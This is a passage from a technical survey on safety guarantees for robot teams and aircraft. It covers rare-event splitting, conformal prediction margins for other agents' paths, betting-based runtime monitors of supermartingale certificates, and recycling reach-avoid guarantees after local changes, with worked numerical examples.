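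These numbers are estimates, not bounds. Ordinary splitting is also unbiased, meaning its average over infinitely many repetitions is correct, but it typically returned zero here, so its rare non-zero results must be far too high. Ten repetitions could all return zero, so agreement between repetitions is weak evidence when all of them may have missed the same kind of failure.

The example has only two aircraft. Blom and colleagues had earlier used ordinary splitting for riskier encounters between several aircraft, where equipment failures mattered less. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) applied splitting to drones and urban air traffic, and also broke down the risk by global failure conditions.

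### Margins from recorded encounters

A simulator has to include every moving agent, but the behaviour of other companies' robots may be unknown. Conformal prediction uses recorded encounters instead of a model of that behaviour. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses it to draw regions around the predicted paths of other agents, and a planner then avoids those regions.

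Suppose robot A has a program that predicts where robot B will go next. Engineers record $K$ encounters that the program wasn't trained on and note the largest prediction error in each. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and use the one in position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ as the margin $q$. With 99 encounters and $\epsilon=0.05$, $q$ is the 95th error. If the next encounter comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is at most $q$ with probability at least 0.95. This guarantee holds for any predictor, but a poor one gives a large margin.

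If the robots collide when their centres are closer than $\rho$, A stays safe by keeping at least $\rho+q$ from B's predicted next position. This assumes that A can always find such a move and carry it out exactly.

The 95% coverage is an average over both the recorded data and the new encounter. Engineers usually record data once and reuse the margin, so an unlucky data set makes the margin too small in all later use. With 99 recorded encounters, the margin covers at least 91% of new encounters with 95% confidence over the data. With 999, it covers at least 93.8% with the same confidence.

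The guarantee is also an average over situations. If one encounter in ten happens at a blind corner and the rest happen in open aisles, a margin that holds in 99% of the open-aisle encounters and only 59% of the corner encounters still holds in 95% overall.

A more serious problem arises when B reacts to A. The engineers recorded the encounters before A used the margin. Once A keeps further away, B may behave differently, and new encounters would then no longer come from the recorded distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) proposes recording new encounters under the new policy, recomputing the margin and repeating until it settles.

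Suppose robot A needs a margin of 0.3 metres to cover B's errors when it leaves no extra space, and each metre of margin it leaves adds half a metre to the margin it needs. If A leaves 0.3 metres, it needs 0.45. Repeating the calculation gives 0.525, then 0.5625, and the margin settles at 0.6. If each metre added 1.2 metres instead, the margin would grow without limit.

Binny and Dixit prove convergence when the product of two sensitivities is below 1. One measures how much the encounters change with the margin, and the other how much the margin changes with the encounters. They measure the difference between two distributions by the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. With this measure, the second sensitivity can exceed 1, although they argue that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. Suppose the error is 0.1 metres in 95.05% of encounters and 2 metres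 in the rest. If another 0.1% of encounters now have the larger error, the distributions differ by only 0.0019 metres, but the 95% margin rises from 0.1 to 2 metres.

In simulations with two and three agents, the repeated method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. Each round requires the robots to record new encounters, and the final guarantee doesn't cover them during this recording.

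*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends repeated calibration to teams with several classes of robots, where the margins affect the team's distributed algorithm. It computes one score per mission because the errors of robots in the same mission depend on one another, so 100 missions with ten robots each give 100 independent scores rather than 1,000. Users can make the margins smaller by allowing a chosen number of robots per mission to exceed them. That number must be zero for a reach-avoid guarantee covering the whole team, since one robot outside its margin can cause a collision.

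If the change has a known limit, a larger margin can cover it in advance. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than 0.02, the 97% margin from the old data still holds with probability at least 0.95. *When Environments Shift* (2026) enlarges the regions around agents that the planner doesn't control, so that the regions stay valid under such changes.

Other methods adjust the constraints during the mission. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) tighten or relax each robot's safety constraint according to the prediction errors it has observed. They tested this on recorded scenes of people and vehicles. They bound how far the predictions distort the constraint on average over time. This average can be small even if the error is large at a critical step, so it gives no bound on the probability of a collision.

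### Watching a certificate while the robots run

The supermartingale certificates described earlier hold only while the robots move as the model assumes. If worn brakes raise the collision probability from 0.1% to 1% per mission, the first collision comes after 100 missions on average. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) look for earlier evidence of such changes by testing whether the certificate's average next value is as low as the certificate requires.

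One step can't settle this, because noise sometimes raises the value even when the condition holds. The monitor therefore bets against the condition. After each step it computes a score

$$W=\frac{\text{change in the certificate}-\text{allowed change}}{B},$$

where $B$ is large enough that $W$ is never below −1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The step then multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda W$. While the condition holds, the average score is at most 0, so the wealth doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. An alarm at 20 thus has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

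In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill in steps of 1 centimetre and slips back 1 centimetre with probability 0.25. The certificate is the distance to the target. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the expected wealth stays constant while the slip probability is 0.25. If that probability rises to 0.5, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If it rises only to 0.26, reaching 20 takes about 11,500 steps even with the best fixed stake.

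Real faults may affect only part of the state space, and a monitor that bets on the overall average can miss them. Giacobbe and colleagues let the monitor predict the next score from all past scores equally, mainly from recent ones, or mainly from ones in nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm, with the median delay in observations where they reported one:

| Change in the system | All scores | Recent scores | Nearby states |
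|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, commands 5% too weak | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, commands 20% too weak | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

For 16 learned controllers with neural certificates, the version based on nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs in disturbed settings, compared with about 11% for the other two versions.

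A warehouse mission of 100 steps would end long before any of these alarms, so a fleet would have to carry the monitor's wealth over from one mission to the next. Teams also need more monitors. If ten robots have one certificate for each of their 45 pairs, keeping the total false-alarm probability at 5% raises each monitor's alarm threshold from a wealth of 20 to 900, which takes 2.3 times as long to reach at a steady growth rate. None of the experiments involved a robot team. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate still holds, as the 5% case in the table shows.

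### Keeping part of a guarantee after a change

Operators sometimes know where the robots' motion has changed, for example because someone has spilled oil in one room. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) computes, without a model of the new motion, how much of a reach-avoid guarantee still holds after such a change. It treats the affected region as unsafe.

The reach-avoid supermartingale $V$ has to decrease on average only where it is below $\frac1{1-p}$. If $V$ is at least $m$ throughout the changed region, with $m\ge1$, lowering $p$ until $\frac1{1-p}=m$ removes the region from this requirement. The new guaranteed probability is therefore

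$$p'=\min\left(p,\;1-\frac1m\right).$$

Lutz and colleagues prove that this is the largest probability that the same certificate can guarantee for every possible change in the region, including one that traps the robot there forever.

For the docking cart, $V(x)=e^{2(x-2)}$ proved a success probability of at least 0.982 from 2 metres. If oil covers the floor between 3 and 3.2 metres, behind the cart, the lowest value of $V$ in the spill is $e^2=7.39$, so the guarantee falls to 0.865. If the oil is at 1 metre, between the cart and the dock, $V$ is below 1 there and no longer gives any guarantee.

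The tests used a simulated warehouse with nine rooms and a separate neural policy and certificate for each move between neighbouring rooms. A change in room 2 lowered the guarantee for the move from room 4 to room 5 from 0.88 to 0.70. The planned route from room 0 to room 8 went through room 2 and lost its guarantee. A shortest-path search then found another route whose four guarantees multiply to 0.34.

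Across 63 combinations of a move and a changed room, recycling was about a thousand times faster than training a new certificate, which took 15 minutes on average. For complete routes, recycling gave an average guarantee of 0.38, compared with 0.20 for new certificates trained from scratch and 0.42 for old ones that the training program refined. The biggest loss came when the changed room was next to the target room, where recycling gave 0.24 and refining gave 0.40. The certificates for the last moves had unnecessarily low values in the changed rooms, and every route had to use one of those moves.

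All these tests involved a single robot. For a team with a joint certificate, the changed region contains every joint state in which at least one robot is in the spill. If one robot's normal route crosses the spill, the certificate is probably below 1 in some of those states, in which case the whole team loses its guarantee.
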